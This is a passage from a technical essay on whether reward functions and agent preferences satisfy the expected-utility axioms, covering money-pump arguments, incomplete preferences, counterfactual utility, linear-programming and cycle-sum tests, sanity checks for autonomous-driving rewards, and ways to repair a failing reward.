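2. The trader offers bread for the chocolate at no charge, and the agent accepts.
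3. The trader offers the apple for the bread at no charge, and the agent accepts.

The agent has its apple back but has lost the fee, and the trader can start again. A company could lose money the same way if it always preferred the language model that wins on a majority of metrics. In the earlier benchmark example, it would pay for each switch from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, then to Qwen1.5, then back to GPT-4.

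The argument assumes that the agent values money and that its preferences stay the same when money is involved. It also assumes that going in a circle has no value of its own, which is false for a tourist who enjoys travelling between three cities.

This version also works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. If the agent knows that all three offers are coming, it can see that accepting the second would eventually leave it with an apple. It prefers chocolate to an apple, so it stops after the first trade, with chocolate that it was happy to pay for. More elaborate money pumps are designed to exploit even agents that know every offer in advance. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book in 2022 with money-pump arguments for all four axioms.

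### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* also has an argument that doesn't involve money. An agent is about to retire and must choose a successor, which will then face one of several situations. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The agent is a "consequentialist", which here means that its choice depends only on the list of lotteries available to it.
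- The agent is "reflectively stable". If some successor would produce the same results as the agent in every situation, the agent chooses that successor, or something that gives the same overall lottery.

These can conflict. Suppose an agent sends a taxi to neighbourhood A or B and wants an even split between them, so it tosses a fair coin whenever both are available. It has to choose a successor in two different cases.

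In the first case, both neighbourhoods will certainly be available. One successor would toss a fair coin, and the other would choose A a quarter of the time. In the second case, there is a 50% chance that roadworks will force the taxi to B. One successor would choose A whenever it could, so the taxi would go to A half the time. The other would toss a fair coin, so the taxi would go to A a quarter of the time.

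In both cases, the agent is choosing between a 50% and a 25% chance of A. But the successor that behaves like the agent offers 50% in the first case and 25% in the second. A consequentialist must choose the same way both times, so in one of the cases it replaces itself with a successor that behaves differently.

The general proof uses the same construction. A stable consequentialist can't turn down a change to the probabilities in one situation and the opposite change in another. So in the space of lotteries, all the changes it turns down lie on one side of a plane or on the plane itself. The direction perpendicular to the plane gives each outcome a utility. For changes on the plane, the agent needs a second utility to break the tie, then perhaps a third, and so on.

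The theorem therefore doesn't establish continuity. A van company that puts low cost strictly first can be stable. In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond made a related argument from decision trees in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*.

The theorem also requires stability in every conceivable situation, including ones where any action can lead to any outcome. This limits what can count as an outcome. If "the taxi never left A" were an outcome, there would have to be a situation in which driving to B led to never having left A.

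### Does any theorem require complete preferences?

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit expected utility must be following a dominated strategy somewhere. Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that none of the theorems people cite for this claim proves it.

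| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't require completeness |
|---|---|---|
| vNM and Savage's theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms maximise expected utility | Completeness is one of the axioms |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability can lead to bets with a guaranteed loss | They concern beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns beliefs, not preferences |
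| Complete class theorem | A policy that isn't dominated maximises expected utility | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

We can illustrate the money pump argument for completeness with the earlier driving policies. A company with no agreed weights prefers the improved Quick, at (5, 2), to the old Quick, at (4, 1), but has no preference between Gentle, at (0, 4), and either version of Quick. It might swap the improved Quick for Gentle and then Gentle for the old Quick, which would leave it worse off on both signals.

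But the company's preferences don't require either swap. Thornley suggests never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The company would then refuse the old Quick, because it had already given up the improved one, and keep Gentle.

Thornley proves that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down X, and the rule now forbids Y because Y is worse than X. Following the rule would go against the agent's preferences only if the remaining option, Z, were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have foreseen that both later options were worse and kept X.

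Gustafsson's argument for completeness assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Under this assumption, swapping Gentle for the old Quick is not a mistake, so the first swap must be. The assumption resembles the "consequentialism" in the successor theorem. Thornley responds that even if the assumption is a sound standard of rationality, it is a poor prediction about advanced AI, because an agent that remembers what it turned down is safe from every money pump for completeness. This objection also affects the other axioms, since Gustafsson's arguments for them assume that preferences are complete.

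A commenter on the post objected that the cited results are plainly theorems about coherence, and that by Thornley's standard there would be no impossibility theorems about voting either. The commenter also asked for an example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley accepted that there are coherence theorems on a looser definition, but pointed out that they still don't show that every agent without a utility function will follow a dominated strategy in some situation. That seems right, and what to call the theorems matters much less than whether to accept their assumptions.

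In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth makes the stronger objection that agents with incomplete preferences miss out on gains. In his example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and swap it only if both prefer the new one. John's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 2, 3 and 1, and David's are 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

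Suppose half their evenings start with mushroom and an offer of anchovy, and the other half with anchovy and an offer of pepperoni. With the vetoes, John averages 1.5 points and David 2. If they agree to give up both vetoes, they eat anchovy just as often but get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and each gains half a point. If one offer is more common than the other, they can randomize when each veto applies to keep the amount of anchovy the same. Wentworth concludes that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them.

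Wentworth also lists some weak points. The friends must have the same beliefs about which offers will come, and they plan ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade. Thornley had already pointed out the drawback of trading only for something strictly better. An agent that looks ahead can accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni without completing its preferences. The example therefore shows that a veto is a bad way to handle missing preferences, but not that they must be completed.

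A designer can therefore leave some comparisons open, but the agent will need to remember what it has turned down. Whether the company should accept the old Quick in place of Gentle depends on whether it has already turned down the improved version. A Markov reward could produce the right choice only if the state recorded this.

### Fairness between possible futures

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, rejects independence. In his main example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. The couple decide to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan already favours Bob in most possible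 futures.

Garrabrant's general rule ranks lotteries by a geometric average of the parties' expected utilities. If two parties count equally, this gives the same ranking as multiplying their expected utilities.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.7 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

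The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but prefers Atlanta when each is mixed with the same chance of California. A trader might exploit this by waiting until Bob is turned down for the job and then offering to switch them to Boston for a penny. If the couple considered only their remaining options, they would pay for a plan they could have chosen for free. But they still take into account the chance Bob had of going to California, so they refuse.

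The couple avoid the money pump by giving up the first assumption of the successor theorem. The drawbacks are that they need to know the probabilities of things that didn't happen, and that Bob must live in Atlanta because of a job he never got. It is also unclear how far back they should look. Garrabrant would have them follow the plan they would have made in advance, even if they never considered it. An earlier point of view then determines every later choice, as it does when an agent carries weights forward under different discount rates.

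### Do living things have goals that break the axioms?

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that the goals of living things are hard to express as a scalar reward because needs such as hunger and temperature have lethal limits. An animal has to keep each one within bounds instead of maximising it. The paper treats such goals as constraints, which break independence and continuity when they apply to expected values. Having many needs is not a problem by itself, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number and the state can include anything that changes their weights.

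However, lethal limits can apply to individual trajectories rather than to expected values. If a trajectory has utility 1 when the animal survives and 0 when it dies, maximizing expected utility obeys all four axioms, even if death depends on a sharp temperature limit. The violation arises only if the animal has a fixed budget for its average risk. The existence of lethal limits doesn't show whether real animals have such a budget.

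The paper also argues that completeness fails, because evolution produces organisms such as grass and grasshoppers that nobody can rank on a single scale. This is weaker evidence about goals, because a grasshopper could have complete preferences about its own life even if neither organism is better than the other.

### What counts as an outcome?

The couple's preferences might satisfy independence if the outcome were described as "Atlanta after a good chance of California" instead of just "Atlanta". *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) studies a general form of this idea. A doctor's ordinary utility depends on the treatment and what happens to the patient, while a counterfactual utility also depends on what would have happened under the other treatments. With a counterfactual utility, the doctor can count causing the death of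 a patient who would otherwise have lived as worse than failing to save one who would have died anyway.

Koch and colleagues apply the vNM theorem to outcomes that include the decision and the result of every possible decision. Preferences over these outcomes obey the four axioms exactly when they amount to maximising the expected value of a counterfactual utility. The same preferences can break the axioms if the outcomes include only what actually happened.

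The Allais paradox is a well-known example. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Mixing each option in the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing gives the second pair, so these choices violate independence. They make sense if people expect to regret missing a certain $3,000. Getting nothing after turning down $3,000 is then a different outcome from getting nothing when the other option would have given nothing too, so the choices no longer violate independence.

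The same method removes the earlier cycle, in which policy A usually gets a higher return than B, B than C, and C than A. Koch and colleagues treat "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different options. The three winning options then tie for first place, and the three losing options tie for last.

Redescription carried this far makes the axioms trivial to satisfy. If every option counts as different whenever the alternatives change, no set of pairwise choices can form a cycle. Yet an agent that makes these choices one pair at a time, without looking ahead, will still pay a fee to go from A to C, then to B, then back to A. It loses money even though its preferences are transitive under the new description.

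Redescription is more convincing when it adds a detail the designer cares about. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which someone playing Russian roulette must choose between a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death. A counterfactual utility gives 1 point if the first option saves a life that the second would have taken, and half a point if the second saves a life that the first would have taken. If the two outcomes are independent, the first option scores 5/42 on average and the second scores 3/42, so the utility favours the more dangerous option.

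This is absurd in Russian roulette, but Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or demand cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest in 14% of cases and cause one in 12%. A judge who thinks it is worse for the court to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release.

An ordinary utility function requires an additional axiom, that the decision-maker is indifferent to what would have happened under other decisions. The disagreement is then about whether missed possibilities matter, which is a more useful question for a designer than whether independence is rational in general. Koch and colleagues leave the choice of outcomes to the decision-maker. The principle that mere wording should never matter doesn't settle the question either, because it presupposes complete preferences, as Sher and McKenzie (2022) point out in *Incomplete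 preferences and rational framing effects*.

Counterfactual utilities also have a practical limit. A doctor sees what happens under the chosen treatment but not what would have happened under another. In general, data can determine the expected counterfactual utility only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for the result of each possible decision. With just two possible decisions, such a utility ranks policies for a given population in the same way as some ordinary utility. The limit doesn't apply in a simulator that can replay the same chance events under a different action, but it does apply to a car on a real road.

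### Are there reasonable goals outside the axioms?

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal. For every pair, it shows whether one can express all the rankings of policies that the other can. Each of the five methods in the table can express some ranking that none of the other four can.

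| Method | What it maximises | Does it always obey the vNM axioms? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected return, with rewards that depend on a limited memory of the past | Yes |
| Linear temporal logic | The probability that a statement such as "the taxi eventually reaches the station" is true | Yes |
| Limit average reward | The long-run average reward per step | Yes |
| Outer nonlinear reward | A function of the expected return | No |
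| Regularised reward | Expected return minus a term that depends on the action probabilities | No |

The first three methods give each trajectory a numerical score and average the scores, so they satisfy the axioms. A goal that doesn't fit an ordinary Markov reward may therefore need only a different kind of trajectory score, and not every limit of Markov rewards is evidence against the axioms.

Subramani and colleagues ask whether goals that break the axioms are reasonable but don't settle the question. They suggest there may be little to gain from going beyond trajectory scores if designers should judge policies by their lotteries over trajectories and if preferences over those lotteries ought to satisfy independence and continuity. Their comparison can't test completeness or transitivity because they define a goal as a complete and transitive ranking.

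One of Subramani and colleagues' examples is a goal that some trajectory should happen with a probability of at least 50%, with no preference for anything higher. Taken literally, this is hard to defend, since few designers would refuse an increase from 50% to 90% that had no downside. Strict priorities are more plausible. Subramani and colleagues show that some of them can't be represented by giving each policy a single number, even if that number doesn't have to be an average. Yet strict priorities are compatible with reflective stability, and they don't prevent an agent from having an optimal policy. The obstacle may be practical, because Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive methods, including those that allow strict priorities, are too hard to optimise in general.

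## How can a reward function be tested for violations?

The right test depends on what might be wrong. Linear programming can show whether a designer's stated preferences fit any utility function, and whether they fit a weighted sum of the signals. Cycle sums measure how badly comparisons pooled from many people fit a single reward. Another algorithm either finds a Markov reward for a given list of acceptable policies or proves that none exists. Comparing specific trips can show that a reward ranks them differently than its designer does, even though it satisfies every axiom. No published procedure appears to check a reward built from several signals against all four axioms.

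### Do the stated preferences fit any utility function?

Suppose a designer compares some lotteries over K outcomes, whose unknown utilities are v1 to vK. If the designer says that lottery p is better than lottery q, the utilities must satisfy

(p1 − q1)·v1 + ... + (pK − qK)·vK > 0.

Each comparison gives one such inequality, or an equation if the two lotteries are judged equally good. The probabilities are fixed numbers, so checking whether all of these conditions can hold at once is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) uses the test to find which rankings of a finite set of lotteries are compatible with expected utility. *Random Rank-Dependent Expected Utility* (2021) points out that a complete ranking of n lotteries needs only n − 1 inequalities, because each lottery need only be compared with the next one down.

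Solvers don't handle strict inequalities directly, so an engineer can keep the utilities between 0 and 1, require every gap to be at least ε, and maximize ε. The comparisons fit a utility function if the largest ε is above zero.

Take the van company with a cost budget, and treat Slow, Fast and Stop as three outcomes. The company makes three statements:

1. Slow is better than Fast, so v(Slow) − v(Fast) > 0.
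2. An even mix of Fast and Stop is better than an even mix of Slow and Stop, so ½·v(Fast) − ½·v(Slow) > 0.
3. Slow is better than Stop, so v(Slow) − v(Stop) > 0.

Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 0 > 0, so no utilities satisfy both. The multipliers 1, 2 and 0 are a certificate of this, which anyone can check by hand. The third multiplier is 0 because the conflict involves only the first two statements.

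When the test fails, there is always a certificate proving it. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) states the underlying theorem, which is that either suitable utilities or suitable multipliers exist, but never both. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) describes the idea as a rule of thumb that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them is a single inequality that cannot hold.

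The multipliers also show what is wrong with the preferences. If we pick the first statement with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, taking the preferred option each time gives Slow, Fast and Stop a probability of 1/3 each, and so does taking the rejected option. Transitivity and independence together would make the lottery over preferred options strictly better than the lottery over rejected options, but the two are identical. A failed test therefore means the preferences violate transitivity or independence. Transitivity fails if the conflicting statements form a cycle. Here they don't, so the preferences violate independence.

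The test can't detect violations of continuity. A designer who puts safety strictly first might reject a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, but a large enough finite penalty would give the same answer, as it would for any finite list of such answers. The test also leaves out missing answers, so an engineer who wants to check completeness has to count how often the designer says "I can't compare these".

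### Do they fit a weighted sum?

The second test replaces each outcome's utility with a weighted sum of its signals, so only the weights are unknown. *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) sets up a problem of this kind, in which a chief executive has ranked some job candidates. The aim is to check whether the ranking fits the model when the weights on three criteria are unknown.

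The taxi company that preferred the balanced shift passes the first test because the product of its rides is a valid utility, but it fails the second because its two comparisons require w2 > 2·w1 and w1 > w2. Adding these gives 0 > w1, which is impossible if w1, the weight for rides in A, can't be negative. The certificate contains both comparisons and this condition on w1.

If preferences pass the first test but fail the second, they are compatible with the axioms but not with a weighted sum of these signals. The value of one signal may depend on the level of another, as it does for the taxi company, or a signal may be missing. A single comparison can reveal a missing signal, because no weights can explain why the designer prefers one of two trips with identical totals on every signal.

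A conflict may also come from a mistaken comparison. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) allows for errors either by loosening every inequality slightly or by letting a limited share of the comparisons be wrong. *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (2025) finds the smallest number of statements whose removal would end the conflict. The decision-makers then see the conflicting sets and choose which statements to withdraw. Their choice matters because a certificate shows only that some of its statements must be withdrawn, not which ones are mistaken.

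### How large are the cycles in pooled comparisons?

Companies that train language models often collect comparisons from many people, who disagree. The data are then win rates, such as "response 1 beats response 2 two thirds of the time", instead of yes-or-no preferences. The usual reward model assumes that the log-odds of winning equal the difference between the two responses' rewards:

log(p/(1−p)) = r(1) − r(2),

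where p is the probability that response 1 wins.

Differences between rewards cancel around a loop, since r(1) − r(2) + r(2) − r(3) + r(3) − r(1) = 0. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* therefore adds up the observed log-odds around each loop of three responses and calls the result the cycle sum, C. If response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability 2/3, then C is 3·log 2, or about 2.08, so no reward can fit all three win rates.

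A nonzero cycle sum doesn't always mean that the preferences form a cycle. Suppose response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 1 beats 3, again each with probability 2/3. The order is transitive, but C is log 2, because C would be zero only if response 1 beat response 3 with probability 4/5. In the paper, a loop is a true cycle only if all three win rates, taken in the same direction around the loop, are above one half by some margin.

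The paper also proves how much a cycle must cost. The "agreement cost" is the part of the training loss that arises because no single reward fits the win rates, and it satisfies

agreement cost ≥ (1/18) × the average of κ·C²,

where κ is p(1−p) for the most lopsided pair in the loop. The average is over three responses drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The bound applies to rewards whose predicted win rates are no more extreme than the observed ones. For the cycle with three win rates of 2/3, and no other responses, it gives a cost of at least 0.012. The best available reward scores all three responses equally and has a cost of 0.038, so in this case the bound captures about a third of the true cost.

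A reward model can hide a cycle if it represents different responses identically. It first turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and responses with the same embedding get the same reward. In the paper's example, an embedding with one feature gives responses 1 and 3 the same reward, so the model predicts that each beats the other half the time, but response 3 actually wins two thirds of the time. Adding a second feature separates them and reveals the cycle. An engineer looking for cycles should therefore start from the raw win rates.

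The experiments used synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As the embeddings became more detailed, the loss from confusing different responses fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. In the joke and sushi data, each person's preferences come from ratings or a ranking and so contain no cycles. Any cycle in the pooled data must come from disagreement between people. When each pair has only a few comparisons, chance alone can produce a large cycle sum.

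### Can any Markov reward produce the desired behaviour?

Sometimes a designer can say which policies are acceptable but has no numbers to offer. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an algorithm for this case. It requires a complete description of an environment with finitely many states and actions:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it visits each state, counting later visits for less.
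2. Do the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same expected return, and each policy from step 2 to fall short of it by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming to make ε as large as possible. If it is above zero, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that no Markov reward works.

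Single-action changes are enough because a policy that no such change can improve is optimal. If an unacceptable policy more than one action away were also optimal, the engineer could move towards it from an acceptable policy one action at a time without losing any return. Step 2 would include the first unacceptable policy on the way, so the algorithm would detect it.

Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Write V(1, 2) for the return from taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. If actions don't affect how often the agent visits each state, the return is a sum of one term per state, and therefore

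V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2).

The two acceptable policies are on the left, so they can't both be better than the two on the right. For a similar reason, no Markov reward on a grid makes the four policies that each always move in one direction better than all the others.

A negative result doesn't mean that the goal breaks the vNM axioms. Like Bowling and colleagues' example, this goal can satisfy all four of those axioms and fail only the fifth. The algorithm can also fail simply because two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward can separate them.

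The requirement that acceptable policies tie is sometimes too strict. If only V(2, 2) is unacceptable in the example, no reward makes the other three policies tie for best with V(2, 2) below them. But giving action 2 a lower reward in both states ranks all three above V(2, 2), with V(1, 1) first. Abel and colleagues count this as success under a looser version of the test.

They also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

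The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and a version of it can search for one reward that works in several known environments. Such a reward may not exist, even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own. If the rewards must come from a short list of allowed values, the problem becomes NP-hard. For a real car, the main obstacle is the first requirement, a complete list of states, because nobody has one for a city's roads.

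### Does the reward agree with its designer?

A reward function can pass every test so far and still be dangerous. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight "sanity checks" and applies them to 19 papers that trained driving agents. Four of the checks identify faults: unsafe extra rewards, wrong preferences between trips, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes that a trained agent exploits. The other four look for warning signs, such as missing signals or two signals that count the same harm twice. Most or all of the rewards failed each of the first three checks.

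The first check is for reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that seems helpful instead of for results. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this, for example by penalising lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies with the same starting point if it adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every step's reward, where Φ gives each state a number. Over an endless trajectory, the added terms cancel, except for the one from the starting state. Of the papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

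The second check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine papers gave enough information to calculate both returns without discounting, and in seven of them the crash had the higher return.

The third check uses the indifference point to measure how much risk an agent with a given reward will accept, as in the amber-light example. Here the indifference point is the probability p of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. If the returns are 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −10 for a crash, p is 0.5, so the agent prefers driving whenever its chance of crashing is below 50%. If a designer wants driving to be worthwhile only when the chance of arriving safely is above 99.99%, the return for a crash must satisfy 0.9999 × 10 + 0.0001 × G(crash)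 = 0, which gives G(crash) = −99,990.

Knox and colleagues convert p into kilometres per crash, counting each trip that ends in a crash as half a trip. The table shows this conversion for a 10-kilometre trip, with success worth 10 and staying parked worth 0.

| Return from a crash | Highest acceptable chance of a crash | Kilometres per crash at that point |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 50% | 15 |
| −50 | 16.7% | 55 |
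| −990 | 1% | 995 |
| −99,990 | 0.01% | 99,995 |

A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable under even the most cautious of the nine rewards. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

These figures describe older research, but the check is just as useful for new rewards. The fixed driving reward that Distelzweig and colleagues used in 2026 gives 1 point for arriving and −4 for a crash at 10 metres per second. If staying parked is worth 0 and we ignore the smaller terms, p is 0.8, so the reward favours driving over staying parked whenever the crash risk is below 20%. That may be fine for training in a simulator, but not as a safety standard for a real car.

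One defence of small crash penalties is that an untrained driving agent crashes often, so a large penalty would teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value. The final reward then reflects the right attitude to risk, and any weaker penalties serve only to help the agent learn.

### Scoring the agreement

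Single comparisons can reveal a fault but don't show how well a reward does overall. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compares the reward's ranking of trajectories or lotteries with a person's. It is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that both rank the same way, Q is the number they rank in opposite ways, X is the number tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

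Suppose success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A drive with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably reverse those two but agree with the rest of the order. The two rankings would then agree on five of the six pairs of options, for a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score weights all pairs equally, so this dangerous mistake lowers it no more than a trivial one would.

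Muslimani and colleagues assume that the person's preferences are transitive. If three comparisons form a cycle, any strict ranking must disagree with at least one of them, and the best possible score is 1/3. A low score can reflect inconsistent preferences instead of a bad reward, which is a good reason to run the linear-programming test first.

In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a simple game about finding food and water. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own performance measure, so the study doesn't show how well the coefficient works with a real expert's less tidy judgements.

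*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements and a harder task. Another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, using comparisons that one of the researchers had made from video clips. Agents trained on the rewards from the six practitioners who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, against 20% for the other five. With groups this small, the true size of the difference is very uncertain. Tuning was still slow, taking an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

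Engineers can calculate the coefficient without training an agent, so it is a quick way to reject bad rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many weighted-sum rewards for a racing game in which fully training one agent takes about ten days. They trained agents only on the rewards with the highest coefficients. The preferences came from another AI model that compared the agents' trajectories and videos, so a high coefficient meant agreement with that model, not necessarily with a person.

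### Finding the weights by asking questions

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) use comparisons to build the reward from the start. The designer lists the basic objectives, such as saving time and avoiding collisions, and chooses measurable signals for them. Mapping which signals cause others helps the designer remove duplicates. The weights then come from answers to questions about invented pairs of trips.

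Each answer rules out part of the range of possible weights. Suppose a designer would give up one point of comfort for one point of progress, but wouldn't give up two. The weight on progress must then be between one and two times the weight on comfort. The next question might be whether the designer would give up three points of comfort for two of progress. The answer would halve the remaining range. The number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of signals, apart from a logarithmic factor.

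Shi and Knox's method asks only questions that earlier answers leave open, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, but it also means the method can't detect a violation. Some weights will always fit the answers, even if the designer's preferences break independence or don't fit a weighted sum at all. An engineer who wants to test for violations as well as find weights would need to add some redundant questions. For example, a weighted sum implies that the designer will make the same trade between progress and comfort on a smooth trip as on a rough one. If the answer changes, no fixed weights fit. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unclear how well people can answer questions about invented trips.

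### Has anyone checked all four axioms?

The closest published tests examine the choices of language models, not reward functions. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, test each of the four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Ask each question twice with the options in a different order, and count inconsistent answers or refusals to compare as failures.
- **Transitivity.** Ask about every pair in a set of three options and look for cycles.
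- **Continuity.** Offer $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, raise the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and check that the choice switches only once.
- **Independence.** Mix both options with the same third lottery and check that the preference doesn't reverse.

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often. However, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their money in the continuity and independence tests, so those results partly measure how well a model follows an instruction. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) runs a similar set of six tests. The models largely passed, but the position of the options affected the choice when two options were nearly identical. This bias matters if a model's judgements are the standard for a reward, as in the racing game.

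Li's computer-checked version of the vNM theorem includes a section on learned rewards, but its condition for them covers only completeness and transitivity. The section also assumes its conclusion instead of proving it. Any reward function that gives each outcome a finite number and ranks lotteries by their average reward would meet the condition anyway.

The gap may exist partly because a fixed weighted sum doesn't need an audit, since a short proof shows that it satisfies the axioms. The objectives that do need one contain something besides a weighted sum, such as a budget or a minimum, and an engineer can audit them by combining several simple checks. If an objective gives every policy a finite score, its preferences are complete and transitive, but a rule that compares policies two at a time has to be searched for cycles.

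To test independence, the engineer can flip a coin at the start of each run to choose between two policies, then compare the mixture's score with the average of the policies' separate scores. A gap between the two, like the one for Quick and Gentle under the lowest-signal rule, suggests a violation but doesn't prove one, since cubing a weighted sum also creates a gap. A violation is proven if A beats B but loses to it after the engineer mixes both with the same C. If training rescales rewards within a group, the engineer should also score the same two answers alongside different third answers, because changing the third answer reversed their order under GDPO.

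No finite set of comparisons can establish continuity, so the engineer has to read the formula and look for infinite penalties, hard limits on expected totals and strict priorities. The other checks usually rely on simulated runs, and rare crashes make the scores from those runs noisy. If a crash happens once in 10,000 trips and subtracts 99,990 points, a test of 1,000 trips will usually contain no crashes, but a single crash would lower the average score by about 100 points.

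## What is the smallest change that repairs a failing reward?

A repair can be small because it changes few of the designer's preferences, adds little to what the agent has to remember, or leaves standard training almost unchanged. The smallest repairs add a missing signal or rewrite a bonus, and the designer gives up nothing. Larger ones add memory, and the largest give up an axiom.

Counting altered preferences doesn't always identify a single smallest repair. The van company with a limit on expected cost prefers Slow to Fast, but prefers an even mix of Fast and Stop to an even mix of Slow and Stop. Withdrawing either preference removes the conflict and would let the company train on an ordinary reward with no extra memory. Fast becomes the best choice if the company withdraws the first preference, and Slow does if it withdraws the second. Since each repair changes just one preference,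 the company still has to decide which preference it actually holds.

### Adding a missing signal

The taxi company's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, but no weighted sum of rides in A and rides in B represents them. A weighted sum does represent them if the company adds a third signal, the product of the two ride counts. With weights of 1, 1 and 2, the balanced shift (1, 1) scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while staying in A scores 3 and leaving for B at once scores 2. The utility is linear in the three signals, though not in the ride counts alone. Pareto indifference also holds again, because the two coin tosses that violated it now differ on the third signal.

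Computing a product of two readings from the same step requires no memory. For example, a designer who minds hard braking mainly when passengers are standing can multiply the braking force by the number of standing passengers and use the result as an ordinary signal. The taxi's product combines totals from a whole shift, so the state must also record those totals.

Each new signal needs a weight, and eight signals have 28 pairwise products that could be added as new signals. With enough extra signals, some set of weights will fit any finite list of answers that is consistent with expected utility. An engineer should therefore test a new signal on comparisons that were not used to choose it.

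Extra signals can't repair preferences that break the axioms. The linear-programming test showed that no utilities for Slow, Fast and Stop fit all the preferences, so no new measurement of the trips would remove the conflict.

### Rewriting a guidance bonus

Adding a bonus for behaviour that seems helpful doesn't violate the axioms, because each trajectory still gets one number. But it can change which policy is best. For example, if a van earns a point for every block it moves towards its depot and loses nothing for moving away, it can earn points forever by driving back and forth.

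Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known "bugs" in such bonuses to the lack of the safe form mentioned earlier, in which a move from state s to state s′ adds

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

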